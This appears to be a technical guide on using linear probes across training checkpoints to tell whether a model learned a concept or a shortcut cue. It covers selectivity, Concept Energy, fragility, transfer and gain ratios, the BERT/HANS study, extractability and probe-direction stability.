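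These formulas work badly for very small test sets and for scores close to 100%. At step 1,000, one of the moral probes in OLMo-2 1B classified all 16 test examples correctly, which gives a standard error of zero. Another classified 14 of the 16 correctly. The Wilson interval, which handles such cases better, runs from 81% to 100% for the first probe and from 64% to 97% for the second. Reblitz-Richardson therefore draws no conclusion about which kind of moral content the model learned first.

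Error bars based on the test texts leave out the variation from fitting the probe. The company should repeat the fit on several random splits and report the spread, which can be large. For another moral probe, Reblitz-Richardson found that average accuracy across the layers first reached 70% at step 4,000 for two of the four splits and at step 7,000 for the other two. If the texts come in families, the company should resample whole families when it estimates the error bars.

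### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to estimate how much a probe gains from memorising individual words. For a part-of-speech probe, a researcher gives each word a random label, drawn so that the labels are as common as the real ones, and keeps the same label wherever the word appears. The researcher then trains a second probe of the same kind on these labels. They have no meaning, so this probe can succeed only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

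selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task.

A probe that scores 92% on the real task and 70% on the control has a selectivity of 22 points. If it scored 90% and 88%, memorisation could account for nearly all of its success.

The random labels have to be tied to something that recurs in the test data. If the company gave every message its own random label, the training labels would not help predict those of the held-out messages, and any probe would score about 50%. It could instead give a random label to each opening word, so that all messages beginning with "Hello" share one.

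Selectivity would not show whether the probe relies on "refund". A probe that uses only that word scores 98% on the target texts and about 50% on a control task unrelated to the word, so its selectivity is very high. The company still needs the crossed set and a text-only baseline.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning* reports selectivity for 12 properties of words at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, in the pretraining (initial training on general text) of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The control scores changed very little during training, so for many properties the selectivity curve had almost the same shape as the raw curve, shifted down where the control score was positive and up where the control score, measured by R², was negative. For two grammatical properties, including how deep a word sits in the sentence's structure, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint.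 The control task was easier than the real one because the probes could decode a word's identity more easily than its grammatical position. Selectivity still rose steadily for both properties, so a negative value doesn't mean the model is learning nothing.

### Concept Energy

The same researchers also subtract a control task from a measure of how strongly the training loss depends on a concept. They call the result Concept Energy and compute it in four steps at each layer and checkpoint:

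1. They refit a linear probe for the concept and take the k directions in activation space that it uses to separate the classes.
2. For a sample of text, they compute the gradient of the next-word loss with respect to the activation, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. They then find π, the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies within the probe's directions.
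3. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. They therefore compute the optimization engagement, OE = log₂(π / (k/d)), which is 0 when the probe's directions do no better than this average and rises by 1 each time the share doubles.
4. They repeat the calculation with a control-task probe and subtract: Concept Energy = OE(real) − OE(control).

The part-of-speech probe in Pythia-410M uses 15 directions out of 1,024, so k/d is about 1.5%. If its directions captured 3% of the gradient and the control probe's directions captured 1.5%, Concept Energy would be 1. The median value for this probe from step 64 onwards was 0.38, so its directions captured about 1.3 times as much of the gradient as the control's.

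Subtracting the control removes much of the effect of a badly fitted probe. When the researchers trained the part-of-speech probe on 1/64 of the data, peak OE roughly tripled, although the model was the same. Peak Concept Energy changed by only about 6%.

The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. But when the researchers instead used the point at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came before the steepest rise for only 4 properties in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and some curves kept changing after the probe scores had levelled off. Training may therefore still be affecting the concept when the probe curve is flat. The paper covers only pretraining, and the researchers warn that Concept Energy isn't evidence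 that the model uses the concept.

### When accuracy stops rising

Probe accuracy can't rise much once it is near 100%, even if the two classes keep moving apart in activation space. Reblitz-Richardson examined this problem, called saturation, at 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining. The probes had to distinguish moral or immoral sentences from neutral ones in 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Accuracy averaged over the layers rose from 59% at the start to about 94% at step 4,000, then stayed almost flat, reaching 95% at step 36,000.

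Fragility is a measure meant to show changes that accuracy misses. It is the amount of random noise needed to break a probe:

σ* = the smallest σ for which accuracy on h + ε falls below 60%.

Here h is the activation and ε is random noise, drawn separately for each number in the activation from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A low σ* means the representation is fragile. Reblitz-Richardson tried seven noise levels from 0.1 to 100 and recorded the first at which the probe failed.

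A text at distance m from the probe's boundary stays on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every text is on the correct side at a distance of 2, accuracy falls below 60% when σ exceeds about 7.9. If the distance is 1, the threshold is about 3.9. Accuracy without noise is 100% in both cases, so only fragility could distinguish them. But the grid has no noise level between 3 and 10, so the measured fragility is 10 in both.

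The average noise needed to break the moral probe fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. Much of the fall came from changes in the size of the activations rather than from a more fragile representation, because the same noise does more damage to small activations than to large ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to a standard size and refitted the probes, the figure was nearly flat, at 13.8 and 15.0. Researchers who compare fragility between checkpoints or layers should therefore rescale the activations first.

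Reblitz-Richardson also compared fine-tuning on fables and fairy tales, on repeated short statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on writing by Darwin. Each run started from the checkpoint at step 1,000. The moral probe's accuracy at the best layer ended at 74% for the stories and 75% for the other two. The training loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the repeated statements, but only from 4.3 to 4.0 on the stories and from 5.0 to 4.4 on Darwin. The model had evidently memorised the statements' wording, but this had not made moral content any easier to decode with the probe.

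The average noise needed to break the probe was 5.63 after training on the repeated statements, 7.38 after the stories and 6.94 after Darwin. A later analysis replaced the coarse grid with an exact calculation and corrected for activation size. The statements still had the lowest value, 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. But the estimated difference from the stories was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. Because this interval barely excludes zero and the runs were not repeated with different random seeds, the result is weak evidence that repetitive training texts make a representation more fragile.

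In any case, fragility doesn't show whether a probe has found a concept or a cue. If "refund" separates complaints from other texts by a wide distance, a probe that reads only that word will tolerate a lot of noise. Reblitz-Richardson makes a similar point about easy surface differences, such as whether a sentence is about a person or a circuit.

A transfer test addresses that question more directly. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which the action stays the same and a mild word changes its moral meaning, as in "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The pairs were of four types, in which the moral meaning depended on the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no distinguishing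 words with the other three. This is same-probe transfer, with the three types as target data.

In the finished model, the probe averaged 84.8% on the type left out and 85.8% on new pairs of familiar types. A classifier based on word counts reached 59.8%. With a new probe fitted at each checkpoint during early pretraining, transfer rose from 55% at the start to 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, then stayed near that level.

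The comparison rules out a probe that only recognises the particular words in its training pairs. It is weaker evidence that the model computes the moral meaning of the whole sentence. Unlike word counts, a language model's activations can represent both "protect" and "safe" as positive, so a probe could transfer by detecting positive words. This explanation fits some pairs poorly, such as the one whose moral version gives bread to a "hungry" stranger and whose immoral version gives it to a "wealthy" one. A baseline that uses the meanings of single words without their context would be a fairer test.

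## Target and transfer scores: what parallel movement shows and what it does not

Scoring the probes at every checkpoint gives the company a target curve and a transfer curve for its complaint model. Both should rise if the model is learning what a complaint is, but the target curve should rise alone if the model is only learning to spot the word "refund". Other causes can produce either pattern, so the company has to measure how closely the curves move together and then check for those causes.

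### Two ratios

Two simple ratios help with the comparison. They are working definitions, not established measures. Let S be the target score, T the transfer score and c the score expected by chance, and let S₀ and T₀ be the scores at checkpoint zero. Then

transfer ratio = (T − c) / (S − c)

gain ratio = (T − T₀) / (S − S₀).

The transfer ratio describes one checkpoint. It is 0 for a rule that checks only for the word "refund" and 1 for a model that reads the content equally well in both sets. For the model that follows the word on half the texts and scores 99% and 75%, it is 0.25/0.49, or about 0.51.

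The gain ratio measures the change since fine-tuning began. Suppose the probe scores 85% on both sets at checkpoint zero, and fine-tuning raises the target score to 97% but leaves the transfer score at 85%. The transfer ratio is 0.35/0.47, or 0.74, which looks fairly good. The gain ratio is 0, because none of the improvement carried over to texts where "refund" doesn't help.

The gain ratio is unreliable when the target score has hardly moved. If the two changes have independent errors with the same standard error e, the standard error of a gain ratio G is roughly

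(e / |S − S₀|) × √(1 + G²).

With e = 0.015 and G = 1, this is about 0.08 when the target gain is 25 points and about 0.7 when it is 3 points. Early in training, the company should therefore look at the two curves themselves.

### Four patterns

The invented runs below all start with a target score of 0.70 and a transfer score of 0.65. Each cell in the middle columns gives the target score, then the transfer score.

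| Pattern | Step 300 | Step 1,000 | Gain ratio at step 300 | Gain ratio at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel rise | 0.85, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Lagging rise | 0.90, 0.68 | 0.95, 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Plateau | 0.85, 0.72 | 0.95, 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Divergence | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.95, 0.55 | 0.13 | −0.40 |

If the model is learning the concept, the target and transfer scores should rise in parallel. A lagging rise in the transfer score suggests that the model learned the cue first and the concept later, as the small networks of Qiu and colleagues did when the cue was simple. A plateau suggests that the early gains were general but the later ones came from something found only in the target texts. Divergence is the strongest warning of a shortcut, because the transfer score falls below its level before fine-tuning.

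At step 300, the lagging and diverging runs look almost the same, and they can be told apart only after further training. A fall in own-probe transfer is more worrying than a fall in same-probe transfer, because it means that even a probe fitted on crossed texts detects the concept less well.

### BERT and the overlap heuristics

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux measured both kinds of score in BERT as they increased the amount of fine-tuning data. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs, keeping only the pairs labelled entailment (the second sentence follows) or contradiction.

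In MNLI, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the answer is usually "entailment". This rule fails on pairs such as "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer". The test set HANS consists of pairs that fit this rule or one of two related rules about word sequences and grammatical units. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that relies on the rules scores about 50%.

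The researchers fine-tuned the 24-layer version of BERT on 25, 100, 1,000, 8,000 or 16,000 MNLI pairs, with five passes through the data for each. They also trained a model on a mix of 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS pairs. They turned each test pair into two statements, one saying that the second sentence follows from the first and one saying that it doesn't, and recorded the layer 23 activations for both.

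They then applied two probes. The supervised probe was a logistic regression trained on the correct labels. The unsupervised probe, Contrast Consistent Search, uses no labels and looks for a direction in activation space along which the two opposite statements get opposite readings, since they can't both be true. The table gives average accuracy over five runs for the fine-tuned models. The two ratios are calculated from the supervised scores, and chance is 0.5.

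| Training pairs | MNLI, supervised | HANS, supervised | Transfer ratio | Gain ratio | MNLI, unsupervised | HANS, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.22 | n/a | just above 0.5 | just above 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.89 | n/a | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 2.25 | n/a | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
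| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 16,000, half from HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | n/a | 0.84 | 0.65 |

With 16,000 MNLI pairs, the supervised score rose by 0.27 on MNLI and by 0.11 on HANS. Transfer therefore improved less than half as much as the target score, with a gain ratio of 0.11/0.27, or about 0.41. This ratio is approximate because the five HANS runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. Using the lowest or highest run instead of the average would give a ratio of 0.18 or 0.51.

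The choice of layer matters even more. In the model trained on 16,000 pairs, MNLI accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.86 at each of the last four layers, but HANS accuracy was 0.57 at layer 21 and 0.72 at layer 23, giving transfer ratios of 0.21 and 0.61. The researchers had chosen layer 23 in preliminary experiments because it was the most informative for the supervised probe.

Each row of the table comes from a separate model, not a checkpoint of a single run. Models trained on more pairs also get more weight updates, about 10,000 for 16,000 pairs compared with 20 for 25 pairs. At 8,000 pairs, HANS accuracy fell below its level before fine-tuning. The same dip appeared in repeated experiments, and the researchers say it is hard to explain fully. Part of it may be specific to layer 23, where MNLI accuracy was also lower than at the adjacent layers. Someone who stopped at 8,000 pairs would have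 reported divergence, but the result at 16,000 looks more like a slow rise.

The researchers describe splitting the labelled activations into training and test parts, and they report each dataset separately. This suggests that they fitted the HANS probe on HANS pairs (own-probe transfer), though the paper doesn't say so outright. If so, the HANS scores don't show whether a rule fitted on MNLI works on HANS, and such a rule could well score lower there.

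The researchers treat the gap between the MNLI and HANS scores as a measure of how much the model relies on the overlap rules. Own-probe scores alone can't support this, because they measure what information is present, not what the model uses. The model's answers, which stayed near chance on HANS, are better evidence. The gap probably isn't just due to HANS being harder. Before fine-tuning, the probe did slightly better on HANS than on MNLI, as it did for DeBERTa, a related model (0.70 on HANS and 0.68 on MNLI).

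The model trained on both datasets scored 0.83 on each. Its HANS score shows that a probe can score much higher than 0.72 on HANS when the training data discourage the shortcut, but it is not evidence of transfer, because the training data included HANS.

The unsupervised probe stayed near chance on HANS in every model trained only on MNLI. The researchers take this as a sign that the models may rely on the shortcut even more than the supervised scores suggest. But the probe's scores varied widely, from 0.52 to 0.88 across its five MNLI runs at 16,000 pairs, so its failure on HANS may be partly due to the method.

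### Why a cue can win

After fine-tuning, BERT still followed word overlap, even though it had the information it needed to do better. Earlier probing work had recovered who does what to whom from its activations with over 90% accuracy. To explain such cases, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a model adopts the concept depends on how easily it can extract the concept compared with the cue, and on how many training examples show the cue without the concept.

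They measured ease of extraction with minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov had brought to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). MDL is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs. The calculation splits the data into blocks. If there are two classes, each label in the first block takes one bit. For each later block, a classifier trained on all the earlier blocks predicts the labels, and each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.

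Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the first 100 cost 100 bits. If the classifier then gives the correct label a probability of 99% every time, the other 900 cost about 13 bits, for a total of 113. If it gives only 80%, they cost about 290 bits, for a total of 390. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately thus has a low MDL. Lovering and colleagues define

relative extractability = MDL(cue) / MDL(concept).

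If the cue requires 113 bits and the concept 390, the ratio is 0.29. A ratio below 1 means the cue is easier to extract. The researchers let all the model's weights change while it learned to detect each feature, so the classifiers here were not linear probes on fixed activations.

The first experiments used small networks and sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the cue. When the concept was the presence of the number 1, relative extractability was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples had the cue without the concept. When the concept was that the first and last numbers match, relative extractability was 0.001, and the network kept following the cue even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

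The next experiments used 20 sets of English sentences in which the concept was whether a sentence is grammatical. The cues included particular opening words, sentence length and verb tense. For each set, the researchers found the smallest share of counterexamples with which the fine-tuned model reached an F-score above 0.99. The easier the concept was to extract relative to the cue, the smaller the share of counterexamples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the concept was easier to extract than the cue, models learned it even if the two coincided in every training example.

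In the complaint data, 1% of the messages mention "refund" without being complaints. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder a complaint is to detect than the word. A single word is among the easiest features to detect, so the company should expect the target score to rise first. It can also measure this difference in difficulty, called relative extractability, before fine-tuning. The company's data doesn't exactly match the experiments by Lovering and colleagues, whose training sets contained no examples of the concept without the cue, because it includes some complaints that don't mention "refund". Lovering and colleagues also note that they found a correlation and did not show that extractability causes a model to adopt a feature.

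Later work applies the measure to other kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference when a model learns from rewards, using cues whose relative extractability in one task ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured how easily classifiers can extract the overlap cue and a negation cue from a model, and found that methods meant to reduce the model's reliance on such cues made them easier to extract. So if "refund" becomes easier to extract from the complaint model, the model doesn't necessarily rely on it more.

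### Parallel curves without the concept

Both scores will rise if the model learns a cue that the target and transfer sets share. A crossed set built around "refund" doesn't stop the model from relying on "disappointed".

Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) give an example in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned an image-text matching model on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and tested it on those birds and on 348 classes from another collection, NABirds, that don't occur in CUB. For each photograph, the model had to pick the right text, such as "a photo of a Kentucky Warbler" followed by a description of the bird's plumage. Replacing the bird's name with another bird's name cut accuracy by 73 to 91 percentage points, depending on the test set and training method. Replacing the description cut it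 by about 1 to 11 points. Good scores on both test sets would therefore have been weak evidence that the model used the descriptions, because the texts in both sets included the birds' names.

The researchers also fine-tuned six models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, with the name and description together in one text. Median accuracy rose from 74.1% to 86.0% when both parts were present, but fell from 29.9% to 28.1% when the names were removed and only the descriptions remained.

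Fine-tuning can also make many properties easier to read at once, as when Tonmoy's weaker probe improved on banking questions while the model trained on search queries. To check, the company can fit a probe on the same texts for something irrelevant to complaints, such as whether a message mentions a date. If its score rises as much as the transfer score, the rise isn't specific to complaints. This may have happened in the BERT experiment, where fine-tuning on only 25 MNLI pairs raised the HANS score from 0.61 to 0.67 and left the MNLI score unchanged. Twenty weight updates are unlikely to have taught the model much about entailment, so a general change in the activations seems more plausible.

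A third possibility is that the model already represented complaints well before fine-tuning. If the scores start at 92% and 90% and end at 95% and 93%, the gain ratio is 1, but each has gained only three points. Fine-tuning may mostly have taught the model which answer to give. The curves would show that the concept was available throughout, but the company would have to look at the model's outputs to find out whether its answers depend on the concept.

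### Divergence without a shortcut

A low transfer score can mean that the transfer texts are harder, for instance because they are longer or their labels are less clear. This difficulty usually shows at checkpoint zero. If it lowers the transfer score by the same amount at every checkpoint, it reduces the transfer ratio but not the gain ratio. The company can also fine-tune a separate copy of the model on some crossed texts and test it on others to see how high the transfer score can go. The BERT model trained on both datasets served this purpose for HANS.

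The gain ratio can be low because the transfer score starts near its ceiling. Suppose the company wrote the transfer texts itself and made the complaints plainer than real ones. The transfer score might rise from 95% to 97%, while the target score rises from 80% to 97%. The gain ratio would be 0.02/0.17, or about 0.12, even though the probe ends up equally accurate on both sets.

With a frozen probe, the transfer score can also fall because the model's representation has changed, so the company should refit the probe before concluding that the model has lost information. Refitting on target texts doesn't always help, because the model may represent the same information differently in target and transfer texts.

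Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper published without peer review. They wrote biographies of 10,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type, in that order. They trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on all the biographies and then on questions about 5,000 of the people, and another copy on the same biographies and questions shuffled together. The transfer test was a set of questions about the other 5,000 people, whose facts the models had seen only in biographies.

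Both models could reproduce at least 97% of the biographical facts and answered at least 98% of the training questions correctly. On the transfer questions, averaged over three random seeds, the model trained in two stages scored 35.9% and the one trained on the mixture scored 74.7%. Results on the training material alone would not have revealed this difference. The mixed run used more weight updates (about 10,600 versus 7,200) but a similar number of examples.

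Accuracy was generally lower for facts that came later in the biographies. After two-stage training, it fell from 78.9% for birth dates to 16.4% for employers, while after mixed training it fell from 89.0% to 64.8%. Blood type came last but was an exception for the two-stage model, at 31.3%, probably because there are few blood types, so guesses are often right.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained two linear probes to predict the first token of a fact, such as the person's job. They fitted one on activations from biographies and the other on activations from questions. They then scored the question probe on biographies to measure same-probe transfer between formats. After two-stage training, this probe did much worse on the full biographies than on questions. After mixed training, the gap was much smaller.

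But when the researchers cut each biography to the one sentence about the job, the gap shrank to less than 10 points even after two-stage training. The gap therefore came mainly from the length of the text or the fact's position in it, and much less from the difference between a statement and a question. If the company trains on short messages and tests on long ones, its transfer score could drop for a similar reason, even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. The company should match the lengths of the two sets or report the scores by length.

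### Transfer that rises and then falls

A model can also gain transfer during fine-tuning and then lose it. In one of the bird experiments, Onda and colleagues trained a model on names and descriptions but randomly left out the name's direct contribution half the time. The model's ability to match descriptions alone to the 348 unfamiliar kinds of bird peaked around epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its ability to match names to the CUB birds peaked at epoch 60, so a developer who looked only at this target task would keep the epoch 60 checkpoint.

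In an earlier run with nearly the same settings, accuracy on the unfamiliar birds rose from about 13.9% to a peak of 17.5%, then fell to about 14.2% at the checkpoint with the best name matching. Comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that almost nothing had transferred. The timing of the later run's peak is uncertain because the researchers did not test that run between epochs 20 and 60.

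They looked for the same pattern in the six models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with four training methods and three test collections of birds and butterflies. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the description score peaked before the checkpoint that was best at matching ImageNet names, which in these runs was always the last of 11. Chance alone could explain that count, because a score that fluctuated at random around a fixed level would also peak before the last checkpoint 10 times out of 11, or about 65 times in 72.

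The size of the declines is better evidence. In 54 of the 65 cases, the score fell by more than half a point, while repeated tests of the same checkpoint differed by only about 0.18 points. The median decline was between 1.2 and 1.7 points, depending on the training method. The declines are therefore probably real but mostly small. They are in the model's accuracy at matching images with text, not in the score of a fitted probe, and each comes from a single training run. On ImageNet itself, the description score peaked early in only 11 of 24 cases.

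A fall in transfer doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the information. In the bird run, the images still grouped well by class after the decline, but the match between images and descriptions had worsened. For two of the other training methods, mixing the fine-tuned weights with the starting weights recovered part of the lost accuracy.

Much larger falls can occur in small models during pretraining. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five random seeds. Scores on most word-association tests were stable, but scores on three of eight sentence-structure tests peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell with every seed. Accuracy fell from 74% to 24% at recognising the end of a sentence and from 89% to 64% on the order of adjectives.

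In two further runs, Li and Sreedhar swapped activations between the best and final checkpoints and traced the end-of-sentence failure to the first three blocks of the network. A different attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) was critical in each run. They present the work as a source of hypotheses from one very small model and don't claim that larger models behave the same way.

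## Feature directions: settling, rotating, and lining up with the cue

Probe scores show how well a probe can tell complaints from other texts at each checkpoint, but not whether it does so in the same way each time. The company can check this by comparing the probes' feature directions across checkpoints. A direction that has settled may still track the word "refund" rather than complaints. If the direction keeps moving, the representation may still be changing, but noise in the probes or a change in the scale of the activations can look the same.

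### Comparing checkpoints

The company fits a probe on the same crossed texts at every checkpoint, then computes the cosine between that checkpoint's feature direction and the directions from the previous, first and last checkpoints. The cosine with the previous direction shows how fast the direction is turning, and the cosine with the first shows how far it has turned since then. The cosine with the last shows when the direction reached its final position, so the company can compute it only after the run. A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14°, 0.87 to about 30°, and 0.50 to 60°.

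Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one can hide a large change. Suppose the direction turns by 10° from each of ten checkpoints to the next, always the same way. The cosine between neighbouring checkpoints is then about 0.98, but the first and last directions are at right angles, with a cosine of 0.

### The noise ceiling

Refitting a probe on different texts lowers the cosine even when the model hasn't changed. To measure this effect, the company randomly splits its texts into two halves, fits a probe on each half at one checkpoint, and computes the cosine between the two probes. The average over many splits is the noise ceiling, the highest cosine it can expect between checkpoints.

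The ceiling can be very low. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared ten probes for toxic language, each trained on 500 samples from the same data, and their average cosine was 0.25. Someone who saw that value between two checkpoints might conclude that the model had almost replaced its representation of toxicity, when refitting the probe would be enough to explain it. The probes were still much more similar than random directions, which typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero in a space of 2,000 dimensions.

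A simple formula corrects for this noise. Let A₁ and A₂ be the directions from the two halves at one checkpoint, and B₁ and B₂ those at another. Then

corrected cosine = cos(A₁, B₂) / √(cos(A₁, A₂) × cos(B₁, B₂)).

Suppose both ceilings are 0.80. If cos(A₁, B₂) is 0.76, the corrected cosine is 0.95, so most of the apparent rotation was noise. If cos(A₁, B₂) is 0.40, the corrected cosine is 0.50, so the direction has moved. The formula assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent, and it becomes unreliable when the ceilings are close to zero.

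A₁ and B₂ come from different halves because probes fitted on the same texts share some of their sampling errors, so their cosine can exceed the ceiling. This may have happened in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which compared probe directions across versions of Olmo, a family of open language models. The three versions trained further after pretraining had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, a level that probes fitted on separate texts would rarely reach. Their cosines with the base model were 0.72 for the 7B size and 0.83 for the 32B size. The paper concludes that the later training stabilised a direction that the base model already had.

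### Probe weights and class means

The company can also define the feature direction without training a probe, by subtracting the average activation of other texts from the average activation of complaints. This class-mean difference, Δ, shows how the activations change on average between the classes. The weights of a logistic-regression probe show which combination of activations best separates them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the relation between the two for classes with normal distributions of the same shape:

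w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, a table of how much each number in the activation varies and how much the numbers vary together.

An example with a two-number activation shows why the directions differ. Let h = (y + n, n), where y is 1 for complaints and −1 for other texts, and n is noise unrelated to the label. The class means differ only in the first number, so Δ points along (1, 0). But subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise and leaves y, so the best probe has w = (1, −1), at 45° to Δ. If fine-tuning removed the noise from the second number, the best weights would become (1, 0), and the probe's direction would turn by 45° even though the model represented complaints exactly as before.

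Real probes show even larger differences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The probes' weights pointed in a very different direction from the class-mean difference. Their median cosine with a direction nearly identical to the class-mean difference was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper also fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and recorded the cosine between the two least similar fits. The median of this cosine was 0.82 for the weights in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, and 0.99 for the class-mean difference. Any two fits shared three quarters of their training texts, so fits on separate halves of the data would probably agree less.

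*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its data by topic into separate halves. For English texts in one model, agreement between the halves was 0.724 for the mean difference and 0.182 for the probe weights. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose the layers at which mean differences agreed best.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives another reason to look at the mean difference. If a model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it, logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid the other feature. The mean difference doesn't tilt if the other feature is equally common in true and false statements. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also prefers the mean difference for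 specifying a concept. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually goes with the type of bird, results improved steadily as the researchers moved from the probe's direction towards the mean difference.

The mean difference is therefore usually the better choice for tracking stability, but only on crossed texts. On target texts, it would include most of the effect of the word "refund".

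### Changes of scale and orientation

Cosines also depend on the scale of each activation coordinate. Suppose the class-mean difference is (3, 4) at one checkpoint, and fine-tuning then multiplies the first coordinate of every activation by 4. The difference becomes (12, 4), and its cosine with the old one is 0.82, an apparent rotation of about 35°. The model has lost no information, because dividing the first coordinate by 4 restores every activation. Similarly, rotating the whole space moves every direction but preserves the distances between texts.

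A few numbers in a language model's activations are often much larger than the rest and can dominate the cosine. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that cosines computed from the raw activations of one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on the prompts. He therefore divided each number in both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation for that number. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers.

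Probe weights need a similar conversion. If the company standardises the activations before fitting a probe, each weight applies to an activation measured in standard deviations. Dividing each weight by its activation's standard deviation gives the equivalent weight for the raw activation. The company should convert all weights to common units before comparing them.

Alternatively, it can give more importance to directions in which the activations vary a lot. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses

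cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of all the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, so it ignores differences between the probes that hardly affect their scores. In the paper's data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions accounted for most of the variation. For probes fitted on different kinds of true and false statements, this version explained 98% of the variation in how well they transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

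The company can apply the same idea by running the frozen and refitted probes on the same texts at a later checkpoint and correlating their scores. Leask and Al Moubayed instead write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations from the model. Rescaling, rotating or shifting the whole activation space doesn't affect these probes. The researchers report that such transformations partly explain some cases where a base model's probe works badly on a fine-tuned model.

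### Rotation without loss

Tsatsos tested whether rotation makes a probe fail. He trained probes to separate unsafe from safe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were a distilled model, fine-tuned on reasoning texts written by a stronger model, and the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The requests came from XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately include alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" He tested each probe only on types of prompt left out of its training data. He measured rotation as the angle between the base model's and the successor's class-mean differences.

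| Base model | AUROC on base model | Distilled: change in AUROC | Distilled: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUROC | Instruction-tuned: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

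In the distilled models, the direction rotated by 30° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. Small losses are still possible, because the 95% interval for one distilled model extends to −0.045. Tsatsos also notes that the intervals are too narrow because his test rounds shared most of their training prompts. On 1,974 prompts from a separate collection, OR-Bench, the distilled models' AUROC also changed little, by −0.015 to +0.042.

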